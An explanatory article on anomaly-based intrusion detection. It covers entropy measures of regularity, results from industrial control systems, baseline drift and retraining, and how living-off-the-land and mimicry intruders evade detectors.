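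*Holding back later data* means building the baseline from earlier records and counting the alarms it raises on later ones. This directly tests whether the baseline is missing normal activity, and it is more realistic than splitting the records at random. Each alarm still needs investigation, because it could come from a gap in the baseline, a recent change or an attack.

The later records also need to cover more than the earlier ones did. Mahoney and Chan recorded both their training and test data only on weekdays, starting just after midnight and usually stopping between mid-morning and mid-afternoon. Their tests therefore could not show how many false alarms LERAD would raise on weekends or most evenings. An intruder who is active in both sets of records is equally hard to find this way, because the baseline already includes the intruder's behaviour and the detector raises no alarm on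 the later records.

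## Why is normal behaviour harder to define in complex systems?

The more actions a system can perform, the more records are needed to show its normal behaviour, and the number of records needed grows much faster than the number of actions. A system with 10 possible actions has 10³ = 1,000 possible sequences of three actions, while a system with 50 has 50³ = 125,000.

Suppose a detector has recorded 10,000 sequences of three actions, and that every possible sequence is equally common. With 10 possible actions, the chance that the next harmless sequence is missing from the baseline is about 1 in 22,000. With 50 possible actions, the chance is 92%, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would flag most harmless sequences.

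Baselines work because real activity is far less varied than it could be. For the mail program sendmail, a small database of system call sequences was enough to describe normal behaviour. Links between the parts of a system also reduce variety. Two machines with 100 normal states each have 10,000 normal combinations if they run independently, but only 100 if the state of one determines the state of the other.

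### Conditional entropy as a measure of regularity

*Conditional entropy* measures how uncertain the next event is to someone who knows the previous ones. Lee and Xiang (2001), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection*, proposed using it to judge how regular a set of records is before building a detector. The formula is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) × log₂(1 / P(*x* | *y*)),

where *y* stands for the previous events and *x* for the next one. P(*x*, *y*) is how often the two occur together, P(*x* | *y*) is the chance of *x* after *y*, and the sum covers every combination. The result is in bits. Zero bits means that the next event is always predictable, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities.

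Suppose a program opens a file, reads it, then prints or emails it with equal probability, and starts again. Only the third step is uncertain, and it accounts for a third of all events, so the conditional entropy is 1/3 of a bit per event. An office worker who always chooses among eight equally likely actions has a conditional entropy of 3 bits per event. Over nine events, the program can produce 8 sequences and the office worker about 134 million.

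Lee and Xiang measured the conditional entropy of sendmail's system calls, using sequences of 3 to 19 calls to see how well the earlier calls predicted the last one. The entropy fell as the sequences got longer, and was very small once they reached six or seven calls. Forrest and colleagues had chosen a length of six by trial and error. Lee and Xiang also trained a program to predict the last call, and its error rate on normal email fell as the entropy did. Beyond a length of six, its error rates on intrusions were clearly separate from those on normal email.

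Having too few records can also produce a low figure. If every sequence of 18 calls occurs only once, the 19th call looks perfectly predictable because there is only one example of what comes next. Lee and Xiang therefore also tested their predictor on normal records it had not learned from, and longer sequences still gave better results.

Maxion and Tan (2000), in *Benchmarking Anomaly-Based Detection Systems*, tested the effect of regularity by running the same detection algorithm on 165 artificial data sets with controlled degrees of regularity, each with anomalies inserted. The algorithm's performance differed by as much as a factor of ten, so a detector's results on one system are weak evidence about its results on a less regular one. The data were synthetic, so the factor may not apply to a real network.

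Two sets of records can also be regular in different ways. In a second study of sendmail, Lee and Xiang measured how much the patterns in new records differed from those in the training records. The difference was larger for incoming email than for outgoing email. The predictor also made clearly more errors on new records than on training records for incoming email, but not for outgoing email.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

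The best-known case against learning what is normal on a complex network is *Outside the Closed World* (2010), by the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. They asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find attacks when it already worked well for recommending products and filtering spam, and concluded that finding attacks is a different kind of task.

They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't. A shop's recommendation system looks for products similar to those a customer has bought. A spam filter learns from both spam and wanted email, so it needs to model only the differences between them. If the accountant starts receiving emails about a new tax law, the filter will deliver them as long as they don't look like spam. A detector trained only on her normal email has no spam to compare them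 with, so it may flag them because the subject is new.

Such a detector relies on a closed-world assumption, which means it treats anything missing from the records as abnormal. This is safe only if the records cover everything normal, so Sommer and Paxson concluded that reliable decisions require a perfect model of normality. That requirement is slightly too strict, because attacks may score higher than unfamiliar harmless activity. But if the two get similar scores, the model would have to cover about 99.998% of harmless records at Axelsson's hypothetical site for half the alarms to be real.

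Normal behaviour is very hard to define for network traffic because its volume, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change greatly within seconds or hours. Many of these quantities are also *heavy-tailed*, meaning enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the chance that a file transfer exceeds *x* megabytes is 1/*x*^1.5, for any *x* above 1, the largest of 1,000 transfers will typically be around 100 megabytes, and the largest of a million around 10,000. Under a bell curve, the largest value would rise only from about three standard deviations above the mean to about five. The transfer sizes in this example have an infinite standard deviation, so the estimate of it in Denning's formula never converges, however long the learning period.

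Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and what it means to the person who has to respond. If an alarm reports that an office computer has sent ten times its usual amount of data, it is correct whether an employee was backing up holiday photographs or a thief was copying the customer database. Telling the two apart requires knowing the site's policies, which are not in the traffic records. They also pointed to the serious consequences of errors and the scarcity of realistic test data.

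They accepted that anomaly detection can work in narrow, well-defined settings, and advised researchers to begin with a particular kind of attack and explain why their chosen features would reveal it.

### Systems from regular to irregular

Four kinds of system illustrate how much the difficulty varies.

| System | What limits normal activity | Typical harmless surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control system | Physical laws and a fixed process | Maintenance, or a change of product |
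| One privileged program | Its code and its single job | A seldom-used feature, or a new version |
| Office user | Duties and habits | A new task, a trip or a mistake |
| Whole network | Its capacity and the rules of its protocols | New users, devices and services, all at once |

The order is only a rough guide, because a factory that changes its products every day may be less predictable than a clerk with a fixed routine. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose privileged programs over users partly because the programs have a narrower range of behaviour. A network combines the activity of all its users and programs, most of which have little to do with each other.

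Neural networks trained on single programs have had some success. Liao (2002) describes an earlier system that learned the normal system calls of more than 150 programs. It detected 77% of intrusions without a false alarm, but to catch all of them it had to flag about 10% of normal sessions, or 40 to 50 a day at a simulated site with 500 sessions. The test included only 139 normal sessions and 22 intrusive ones. By the rule of three, if 139 sessions produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below about 2%, which could still mean ten false alarms a day.

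### Results from industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical processes such as water treatment by reading sensors and sending commands to equipment such as pumps and valves. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes anomaly detection as well suited to these systems because their normal behaviour is repetitive, the measurements are correlated, and normal data is usually easier to collect than varied examples of attacks.

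Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, present GeCo, a detector that learns an equation for each sensor and piece of equipment. For the water level in a tank at SWaT, a water treatment testbed, it learned

next level = current level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009.

GeCo found this relationship in past readings without any description of the plant. Experts from Singapore's water agency had earlier spent months trying to write a model of SWaT and failed.

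GeCo compares each new reading with its prediction, adds the size of the error to a running total, and subtracts an allowance for ordinary inaccuracy, never letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a set multiple of the highest total reached in the training records. In one attack, the intruder made the reported water level rise by an extra millimetre every second. No single error was large, but the total soon passed the threshold.

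Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors on four public datasets. The table lists the share of attacks detected, followed by the number of false alarms, for GeCo and three of the others.

| Detector | SWaT: water treatment | WADI: water distribution | HAI: boiler, turbine and water treatment | BATADAL: municipal water network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo: learned equations | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
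| SIMPLE: four basic checks | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| Seq2SeqNN: neural network | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| Invariant: learned rules | 86%, 182 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 12 | 100%, 865 |

According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), the test records cover about 79 hours for HAI and two days for WADI. GeCo's eight false alarms on HAI therefore come to two or three a day, which a small team could check. GeCo raised no false alarms on WADI, but two days without one are compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 1.5 a day. The researchers also chose two of GeCo's settings separately for each dataset and did not count false alarms within a minute of an attack.

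GeCo did well with default settings too. On a simulated chemical plant, it learned from only 5.5 hours of records, then detected all five attacks in the next test without a false alarm. Few office networks have normal behaviour that could be learned from so short a record.

How freely sensors vary affects the difficulty of defining normal behaviour more than how many there are. Detectors often get lower F1 scores on WADI, which has 123 recorded variables, than on SWaT, which has 51. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), for example, one detector scored 0.83 on SWaT and 0.62 on WADI. But attacks make up 12% of the SWaT test records and only 6% of the WADI ones, and a lower base rate reduces the F1 score even if the detector makes errors at the same rates. The detector GeCo had an ordinary F1 score of 0.86 on SWaT and 0.48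 on WADI, but it scored 0.70 on both with a version of F1 that doesn't give long attacks more weight.

Even a regular process doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examines two other detectors that scored a randomly chosen moment of an attack on SWaT above a randomly chosen normal moment more than 80% of the time. But their thresholds, set from normal training records, were so low that the detectors flagged about 80% of normal moments in the test. The same study found that GeCo separated attack moments from normal ones only weakly on WADI. This may be consistent with the earlier result, because GeCo had detected 79% of WADI attacks while flagging only 32% of the time they lasted.

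These datasets come from testbeds and simulations. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used records from a working test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 measured channels. The facility was in a steady state in 96% of the record's segments. Blakely altered the readings to imitate nine kinds of attack and ran 11 detectors, allowing each to flag at most 0.1% of normal readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, that limit allows about three false alarms a day, while a 1% limit would allow about 29.

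For seven of the nine attacks, at least one classical statistical method flagged essentially all the altered readings. When the attack made the coolant flow oscillate, the best method flagged only 6% of the altered readings, although a classical method had flagged all of them in the same kind of attack on a simulated chemical plant. No detector detected a replay attack, in which an intruder substitutes old normal readings for live ones. These are the best results for each attack, so an operator who installed a single detector might do worse. The detectors' training records also included the test period, so their results on later records could differ.

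### Whether deep learning has changed the argument

Neural networks can represent far more complicated relationships than Denning's averages, so they might seem to answer Sommer and Paxson. Industry remains reluctant to adopt neural-network detectors that analyse the history of a computer's activity, although *ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that recent ones have reported near-perfect accuracy.

The results from the sodium facility suggest that detectors may do worse on real plants than on simulated ones. On the simulated chemical plant, the better of two neural networks flagged about 90% or more of the altered readings for two of the seven attacks Blakely could test there. At the real facility, it flagged at most 12% for any attack. Two networks are a small sample, and Blakely did not tune any of the detectors to the facility. But Blakely describes a larger comparison by Hartung and colleagues of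 26 deep learning methods and four classical ones. Average scores on real plants were far below those usually published for the simulated plant, and no method was consistently the best.

According to Wolsing and colleagues, the average study of intrusion detection in industrial systems uses 1.3 datasets and compares its detector with 0.5 others. This makes progress hard to judge, since a detector could look like an advance because it happened to suit the one dataset it was tested on.

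More fundamentally, a larger network doesn't supply the missing examples of normal activity. It may generalise from the accountant's logins in Paris and Berlin to accept one from Madrid, which would prevent a false alarm if she were there but would also let in a thief logging in from that city. To distinguish the two, the network needs other information, such as her travel bookings or examples of how thieves behave.

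### Aggregating over time

Aggregating individual events into totals or averages over longer periods can make irregular activity easier to model. Sommer and Paxson noted that traffic tends to be more stable over hours or days than over seconds or minutes.

Suppose an office sends an average of 10 gigabytes an hour with a standard deviation of 2, and that the hours are independent. The daily total then averages 240 gigabytes with a standard deviation of 2 × √24, or about 9.8, so the typical variation falls from 20% of the average to about 4%. In real traffic it would usually fall by less, because busy hours tend to follow one another and one very large transfer can make up most of a day's total.

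Adding up activity over longer periods makes slow attacks easier to detect but quick ones harder. For example, if a thief copies 10 gigabytes in one hour, that hour's total is five standard deviations above average, but the day's total is only one. A thief who copies 1 gigabyte every hour adds just half a standard deviation to each hour's total but about 2.4 to the day's. A system that checks daily totals also cannot detect an attack until the day is over. Wolsing and colleagues cite an attack on a Texas water facility that made tanks overflow for up to 45 minutes before anyone noticed.

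Totals also discard the order of events and most of their content. An intruder who deletes a database with one command adds only one to the day's count of commands. GeCo's running total avoids some of this loss because it checks every reading and accumulates only errors, so it can react quickly to a large error and still catch a small one that persists.

### Narrowing the scope

The other common simplification is to build separate baselines for smaller and more uniform parts of a system. Lee and Xiang measured the effect of doing this on four days of simulated network traffic from the 1998 DARPA test data. They used plain entropy, which measures how varied the connection records are without taking earlier events into account.

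| Division of the records | Average entropy | Equally likely kinds of connection with that entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All connections together | 6.5 bits | About 90 |
| A separate set for each destination computer | 3.2 bits | About 9 |
| A separate set for each service on each computer | 2.8 bits | About 7 |

Most of the gain came from separating the computers. Detectors built on the divided records also made fewer errors on new normal traffic. The benefit could be smaller on a real network, because Mahoney and Chan found that flaws in the laboratory's 1999 traffic could make false alarm rates artificially low.

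Part of the fall in entropy may also be an artefact of dividing the data. A set of eight records can have an entropy of at most 3 bits, however varied the computer's behaviour is. With 100 computers, each baseline gets 1% of the records on average, so the team needs a longer learning period or has to accept more gaps.

Narrow baselines miss attacks that stand out only when someone looks at several parts of the system together. If an intruder takes one document from each of 200 computers, no computer sends much more than usual, but the combined pattern is very unusual. Narrow baselines also don't protect parts of the system that nobody monitors.

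A team can also record less detail. When Lee and Xiang expanded their records of sendmail's system calls to include the files it used, they replaced each file's name with one of three labels: system, user or other. Many of the files were temporary, and including their full names would have made the records very irregular. The labels slightly improved the predictions, but they also put a harmless settings file in the same category as the file that stores passwords, so replacing one with the other would not look unusual.

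Detectors for industrial plants can have a similar weakness if they convert continuous readings into labels. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University identify this conversion as one of three problems with such detectors. If the label "normal" covers water levels from 500 to 800 millimetres, an attacker can raise the level from 510 to 790 without changing the label.

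A detector can miss an attack completely because of what it measures. One of Blakely's detectors measured only how quickly readings changed. It did no better than chance when the attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It did slightly worse than chance when the attack froze readings at a false value, because a frozen sensor varies less than a normal one. A detector that compared the readings themselves with their usual levels separated frozen sensors from normal ones perfectly.

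## What happens when normal behaviour changes?

A baseline that is complete and free of attacks when a team builds it can still become wrong later, because what is normal for the monitored system changes over time. This change is called *drift*. It causes false alarms when new harmless activity falls outside the baseline, and missed attacks when the baseline still includes activity that has stopped being normal. If the accountant moves from Paris to Berlin, her first logins from Berlin raise alarms, but a thief who logs in to her account from Paris raises none.

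Drift is a particular problem for detectors that learn only from normal records. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that changes in harmless activity make such a detector's training data out of date, while new kinds of attack don't, because the data contains no attacks.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

*Sudden* drift happens within hours or days, for example after a software release or a merger. In March 2020 many companies sent their office staff home within the same week, which changed almost everybody's usual login location. *Gradual* drift builds up over months, as when a company keeps hiring. *Recurring* drift follows a cycle, such as the monthly payroll or the annual audit.

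A longer baseline helps with recurring drift because it covers more cycles, but it makes a detector slower to adjust to sudden or gradual drift. After the move to home working, home logins took 15 days to make up half the baseline of a detector that used the past 30 days of logins. For a detector that used the past year, they took six months. If a company grows steadily, the average of a one-year baseline describes the company as it was six months ago.

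Short records can't show which kind of drift is under way. If traffic rises from September to December, the company may be growing, or it may be in the busy part of its year. The detector's baseline for January should be higher than December's if the company is growing, and lower if the rise is seasonal. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026), which presents several years of network measurements, makes the same point about any record shorter than a year.

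### Ways to keep a baseline current

The simplest way to update a baseline is to use a *sliding window*, which keeps only the most recent records, such as those from the last 30 days. Every record in the window counts equally. A second method keeps older records in the baseline but gives them less weight as they age.

SRI International's NIDES used the second method. Around midnight each day, it reduced all the counts in a user's profile slightly and added the counts from the day that had just ended. Javitz and Valdes recommended a half-life of 30 days, which means

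new count = 2^(−1/30) × old count + today's count.

The factor 2^(−1/30) is about 0.977, so old records lose about 2.3% of their weight each day. If a user is equally active every day, the records made in the *n* days since a change in behaviour make up 1 − 2^(−*n*/30) of a long-established profile. Suppose a user starts running a new program, and it accounts for 20% of the user's commands from then on. Its share of the profile reaches 10% after 30 days and 18% after 100.

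Javitz and Valdes gave three reasons for gradually reducing the weight of old behaviour instead of using a window. The system needs less storage and computing because it keeps only running totals. Any window length would be arbitrary because no natural boundary separates past behaviour from current behaviour. Finally, old behaviour should not lose all its influence on a particular day.

NIDES also deleted items whose share of the profile had become very small, so a command the user had not run for a long time counted as new again. This is a drawback for recurring drift. After a year, the records of an annual audit have about 1/4,600 of their original weight, so the next audit looks almost entirely unfamiliar. To avoid this, a detector needs a separate baseline for each part of the cycle, but it can add to the audit baseline only once a year.

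NIDES learned how much of each user's activity was normally new, so it could allow for people who often changed their habits. If new commands usually made up 0.1% of a user's activity, a rise to 2% counted towards an alarm, but 2% would be unremarkable for someone who was always trying new programs.

Many newer detectors have no simple counts to update, so the team has to retrain the model. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes two common approaches for neural networks: training a new network whenever a batch of records arrives, and continuing to train the existing one. Continued training can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the network loses patterns it learned earlier, including ones that are still normal.

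The team can retrain on a schedule or when it detects a change. A schedule is easy to run, but Han and colleagues object that people must label records every round, even if nothing has changed, and that the right interval is hard to know. Retraining on detection needs a reliable test for drift. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), researchers updated the software behind a parking service. The service's processor use had stayed between 22% and 52%, but after the update it often fell to zero or rose to nearly 100%. Their system recommends retraining only if three separate drift tests agree, which took about ten minutes here.

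A change in the data doesn't always make a detector worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) criticises monitors that look only at incoming data, because they cannot measure whether the model has deteriorated. A monitor that tracks the model's errors can measure this, but someone has to keep supplying correct labels.

### How fast a baseline should adapt

Every updating method has a setting that controls how quickly new records replace old ones. Consider a detector that keeps a running mean of daily events:

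new mean = (1 − *a*) × old mean + *a* × today's count,

where *a* is the weight of each new day. If normal activity jumps from 100 events a day to 200, the mean after *n* days is 200 − 100 × (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With a weight of 0.1, it reaches about 152 after 7 days and takes about 22 days to cover 90% of the change.

A higher weight shortens this period but bases the mean on less history. The table assumes that daily counts vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, and that the detector raises an alarm when a count is more than 40 above the mean.

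| Weight of each new day | Days of false alarms after the jump | Days to cover 90% of the change | Typical error of the mean in quiet times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 45 | 1.6 events |
| 0.1 | 9 | 22 | 2.3 events |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 events |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 events |

A weight of 0.1 gives a mean as accurate as a plain average of 19 days, while a weight of 0.5 gives one only as accurate as an average of three days. The less accurate mean causes more false alarms even when behaviour hasn't changed. If the counts follow a bell curve, a company with 1,000 such accounts would get a false alarm about every three weeks with a weight of 0.1, and about every four days with a weight of 0.5.

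These figures also assume that the detector includes flagged days in its mean. If it leaves them out, the mean stays at 100 and the false alarms never stop. But including them means that nine days of an intruder's activity would also become normal, which an attacker can exploit.

Gradual drift has no end date, so the detector never catches up. Suppose activity rises by *d* events every day and the baseline is the average of the last *n* days. The baseline is then too low by *d*(*n* + 1)/2, and with a daily standard deviation of *σ* it also has a random error of about *σ*/√*n*. A longer window increases the first error and reduces the second. The best compromise is roughly

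*n* = (2*σ*² / *d*²)^(1/3).

With a standard deviation of 10 and growth of 0.1 events a day, the best window is 27 days and the combined error is about 2.4 events. With growth of 1 event a day, the best window shrinks to 6 days and the error rises to 5.4. With growth of 10 a day, the best window is a single day and the error is about 14, more than the ordinary day-to-day variation. At that rate, no window gives a baseline that is both current and well estimated. A detector could estimate the growth and project it forward, but the estimate also requires data, and the projection fails when the growth stops.

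The limit is stricter for detailed baselines, which need more records. Javitz and Valdes considered a user with 100 commands and 1,000 files, which makes 100,000 possible combinations. Users at SRI produced about 2,000 log records a day. Even if every record named both a command and a file, it would take 50 days to collect an average of one record per combination. Adding the hour of the day would extend this to more than three years. Javitz and Valdes wrote that the user "will have changed job assignments, changed jobs, or possibly died" by the time NIDES had enough data.

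They therefore had NIDES score each measure separately. This needs far fewer records, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary behaviour. In their example, a user who works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. opens a certain file only in the hour after lunch. If someone uses it heavily at 9 a.m. one day, NIDES does not flag it, because the file and the hour are each normal for that user.

### Measured losses over time

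An early study of drift, *TESSERACT* (2018), tested malware classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless software. Pendlebury and colleagues trained three classifiers on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. The F1 scores averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the two years. All three classifiers had scored higher when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, which let the classifiers learn from apps newer than those in the test.

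Retraining recovered much of the loss but required labelling more apps. For the first classifier, labelling the 1% of apps whose classifications were least certain each month, 709 in total, raised the average from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 10% raised it to 0.80, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. Labelling every app would mean handling about 99 a day, more than the 80 an earlier study estimated an average company could manage. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Part of the decline came from changes in malware, so these scores don't measure how quickly normal behaviour drifts.

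Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) tested anomaly detectors over a longer period in *AnoShift*, using ten years of traffic from Kyoto University. They trained each detector on records from 2006 to 2010, then tested it on other records from those years and on records from later years. The table shows how often a detector scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless connection. Guessing would give 50%.

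| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (neural network) | 93% | 87% | 35% |
| Local outlier factor | 92% | 79% | 35% |
| Isolation forest | 86% | 75% | 27% |
| Autoencoder | 81% | 44% | 20% |

By 2014 all four did worse than guessing, because recent attacks looked more like the old normal traffic than recent normal traffic did. One likely cause is that look-ups of internet addresses rose from 4% of the traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. But the traffic came from decoy machines, and 89.5% of it was attacks, so an ordinary office network might change more slowly or in other ways.

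More recent studies have found that models become noticeably less accurate within weeks or months. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* describes a forecasting model that was trained on one year of traffic and then ran for 20 months without retraining. On 40 sets of measurements, its error passed 1.5 times the initial level after about 2.3 months, so the paper suggests retraining such models every two to three months. *FlowXpert* (2025) reports a faster decline. A week after it was trained on data from 1 March 2021, a traffic detector wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless traffic and detected only 44% of malicious traffic. By 22 March its false alarm rate had risen so much that it needed retraining.

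Drift can also make the alarm threshold inaccurate while the scores still separate malicious files from harmless ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a malware classifier month by month after training it on three months of files. In every month, the classifier scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. But the threshold, which was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At a site with 100,000 harmless events a day, the higher rate would mean 620 daily false alarms instead of 100. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month. A team that tracks only how well the scores separate the two groups would miss this problem, so it should also track how often alarms go off.

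### Losses after software changes

In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how software changes affect anomaly detectors. They trained eight detectors on system calls from a server running version 6.2 of WordPress, a program for building websites, and tested them on versions 4.8 and 5.6. DeepLog, a neural network that predicts the next log entry, had a detection rate of 93% on version 6.2 and 92% on version 4.8. But the share of its alarms that were real fell from 96% to 59%, which meant about 18 times as many false alarms for each real one. On version 5.6, which is closer in age to 6.2, 83% of alarms were real.

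The test went from a 2023 version to older ones and used scripts to imitate users, so a real upgrade could cause a larger or smaller loss. Changing the software that runs the server's containers, the isolated units in which cloud applications run, worsened detection more than changing the WordPress version. After one change of container software, only 52% of DeepLog's alarms were real.

Retraining sometimes improved detection and sometimes made it worse. When Yu and colleagues moved the best of the eight detectors to a different application, its F1 score was 0.93. After they retrained it on a random 10% of the new records, the score fell to 0.67, but with 30% it rose to 0.96. They suggest that a detector retrained on too few new records confuses the old patterns with the new ones. A team that retrains on a small sample should therefore test the new model before replacing the old one. Training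 took only about a minute, so most of the effort went into labelling records by hand.

Han and colleagues observed sudden and gradual drift at a Chinese power company. They ran DeepLog on the logs of more than 20 devices for 18 weeks, starting in October 2021, and reported the number of false alarms for three of the devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original model | Week 18, model updated in week 9 |
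|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Device B's behaviour drifted as its number of users and its file transfers changed. Device C's behaviour changed suddenly around week 9, when a system update and a reboot altered the order in which its services started. One update to the model removed 91% of the later false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. The logs contained no confirmed attacks, so the researchers couldn't check whether the updated model still detected intrusions.

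### Using change records and human confirmation

Someone at the power company presumably knew about the update to device C in advance. Many organisations keep *change records*, which list planned software releases, new equipment and maintenance. Detector operators who have these records can expect a burst of alarms from the affected machine and know where to look for the cause. In the parking service experiment, a record of the release would have given the team the same warning ten minutes before the drift tests did.

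A change record seldom describes the new normal activity. "Upgrade to version 6.2", for example, doesn't list the system calls that version 6.2 makes. The team can run the new version in a test environment first and record a provisional baseline, or start a new learning period for that program alone. Turning off the program's alarms during the change is simpler, but it leaves the program unprotected when people can easily attribute unusual activity to the change.

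Change records also miss a lot of drift. Nobody files a record when staff slowly start using a different program, or when an outside service changes how it connects. Somayaji wrote that "a networked system is a new system every day", because the rest of the internet changes around it. Records work best for sudden changes that the organisation makes itself, and they help only if they reach the people who handle alarms.

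When a change is undocumented, a person can decide whether to add the new behaviour to the baseline, but checking every alarm is rarely practical. At five minutes each, the 3,071 false alarms on device C in week 9 would take about 256 hours to check. Han and colleagues instead compared the model's scores on old and new records and selected a small set of new records that accounted for most of the difference. An operator labelled about 200 log entries for one device in half an hour, and the model learned from the harmless ones.

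That is an average of nine seconds per entry. Some entries were identical, which saved time, but nine seconds is enough to recognise a routine message, not to investigate a suspicious one. Even with about five minutes per case, the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise often couldn't explain an alarm correctly. Confirmation is more reliable when the reviewer can ask the person responsible. The accountant, for example, can say whether she has moved to Berlin, which may never be clear from her login records.

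The number of questions also has to stay small, or people will approve everything. In the best case, Somayaji's pH needed a user's attention once every five days. A company with 1,000 computers would still face about 200 decisions a day at that rate. The company could reduce that number by grouping machines that changed in the same way at the same time, since one software release may cause hundreds of identical alarms. A worm could produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to trace the change to its source.

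Reviewers tend to check only new behaviour, because old behaviour that has stopped being normal raises no alarm. When the accountant confirms that she now works in Berlin, the team has to remove Paris from her baseline as well as add Berlin. Otherwise a thief in Paris can keep using her account until the old records expire.

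## Can an intruder look normal or alter the baseline?

A thief who logs in to an accountant's account from Paris after the accountant has moved to Berlin escapes notice by luck, because the baseline still includes logins from Paris. Other intruders evade detection deliberately, either by keeping to activity the baseline already contains or by gradually changing the baseline itself, a tactic called *poisoning*. Both tactics undermine Denning's hypothesis that harmful activity looks unusual, because an intruder who expects a detector has a reason to look ordinary.

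### Living off the land

An intruder who steals an administrator's password can also use the administrator's tools. Operating systems come with programs for listing accounts, copying files and running commands on other machines. Using such tools instead of malicious code is called *living off the land* (NSA, *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions*, 2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) warned that intruders sponsored by the Chinese state were using built-in network tools to blend in with routine Windows activity. *Masters of Imitation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 81% of attacks involve no malware. Not all of these attacks look normal, since an intruder with a stolen password can still behave strangely.

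Signatures are of little use against such intruders because the programs they use are genuine. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), written with partner agencies in five countries, notes that even a signature for a suspicious command fails if the intruder types an equivalent abbreviation. It therefore advises organisations to keep baselines of their installed software, account behaviour and network traffic. Baselines for administrators should cover their tools and commands, their working hours, the machines they connect to and the order in which they usually run programs.

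Detection is difficult because the baseline is now the main evidence, and it contains ordinary administration that can look suspicious. Administrators routinely list accounts, connect to dozens of machines and copy databases. Automated scanners do equally suspicious things all day, and CISA warns that they can overwhelm analysts with log entries. Some organisations stop monitoring particular tools. CISA's red teams, which imitate intruders to test an organisation's defences, have found that organisations make overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool for running programs on other machines, because administrators use it so often.

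Suppose a company's administrators run a tool an average of 300 times a day, with a standard deviation of 30. An intruder who runs it 10 more times raises the count by a third of a standard deviation, which no usable threshold would catch. But if the company allows the tool on only three machines, a single use from an accountant's computer stands out, so the intruder has to take over one of the three to avoid notice.

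Much of the guide's advice narrows normal activity in this way. The guide recommends choosing a few administrative tools, logging their use in detail and blocking or flagging all others. It also recommends that accounts with control over the whole network log in only to the servers that manage logins. These measures use written rules, as specification-based detection does, and make administrators' work somewhat less convenient. They also require security staff to know how administrators work. Where security staff and administrators work separately, the guide reports, an investigation in a large organisation may take several months while the intruder gains more access.

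CISA's red teams often found that organisations had no baselines, and defenders rarely noticed the teams' activity. This shows that organisations without baselines miss such intruders, but not how many intruders a good baseline would catch. According to the guide, detection is hard even for well-prepared organisations, and no foolproof solution exists.

### What imitation costs the attacker

In a *mimicry attack*, an intruder alters harmful activity to resemble harmless activity. This works because a detector compares only the features it records. Forrest and colleagues' detector, for example, could not distinguish opening the password file from opening a mailbox.

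Many newer detectors record more context in a *provenance graph*, which links each program to the programs that started it and the files and connections it used. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023) reports that attacks made to resemble normal activity still evaded all five such detectors in its tests, and attributes the weakness to systematic design choices. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) judged that no earlier work had fully solved this problem and proposed a more robust detector.

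Defenders can reply that imitating normal behaviour slows attackers down, restricts what they can do, or makes them spend effort learning the baseline. Suppose the accountant uploads an average of 2 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm above 3.5. A thief who tops up each day's total to 3.5 gigabytes steals an average of 1.5 a day, so taking a 500-gigabyte customer database would require about 333 days.

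The thief has to go much more slowly if the detector also checks totals over longer periods. When days are independent, the standard deviation of an *n*-day total is 0.5 × √*n*. With the same limit of three standard deviations, the most the thief can take in *n* days is about

1.5 × √*n* gigabytes.

That is 8 gigabytes in 30 days instead of 45, and stealing the whole database would take about 300 years. Real uploads are not independent, so the actual limit would be looser. A thief who wants only a 1-gigabyte list of customers can still take it in one day.

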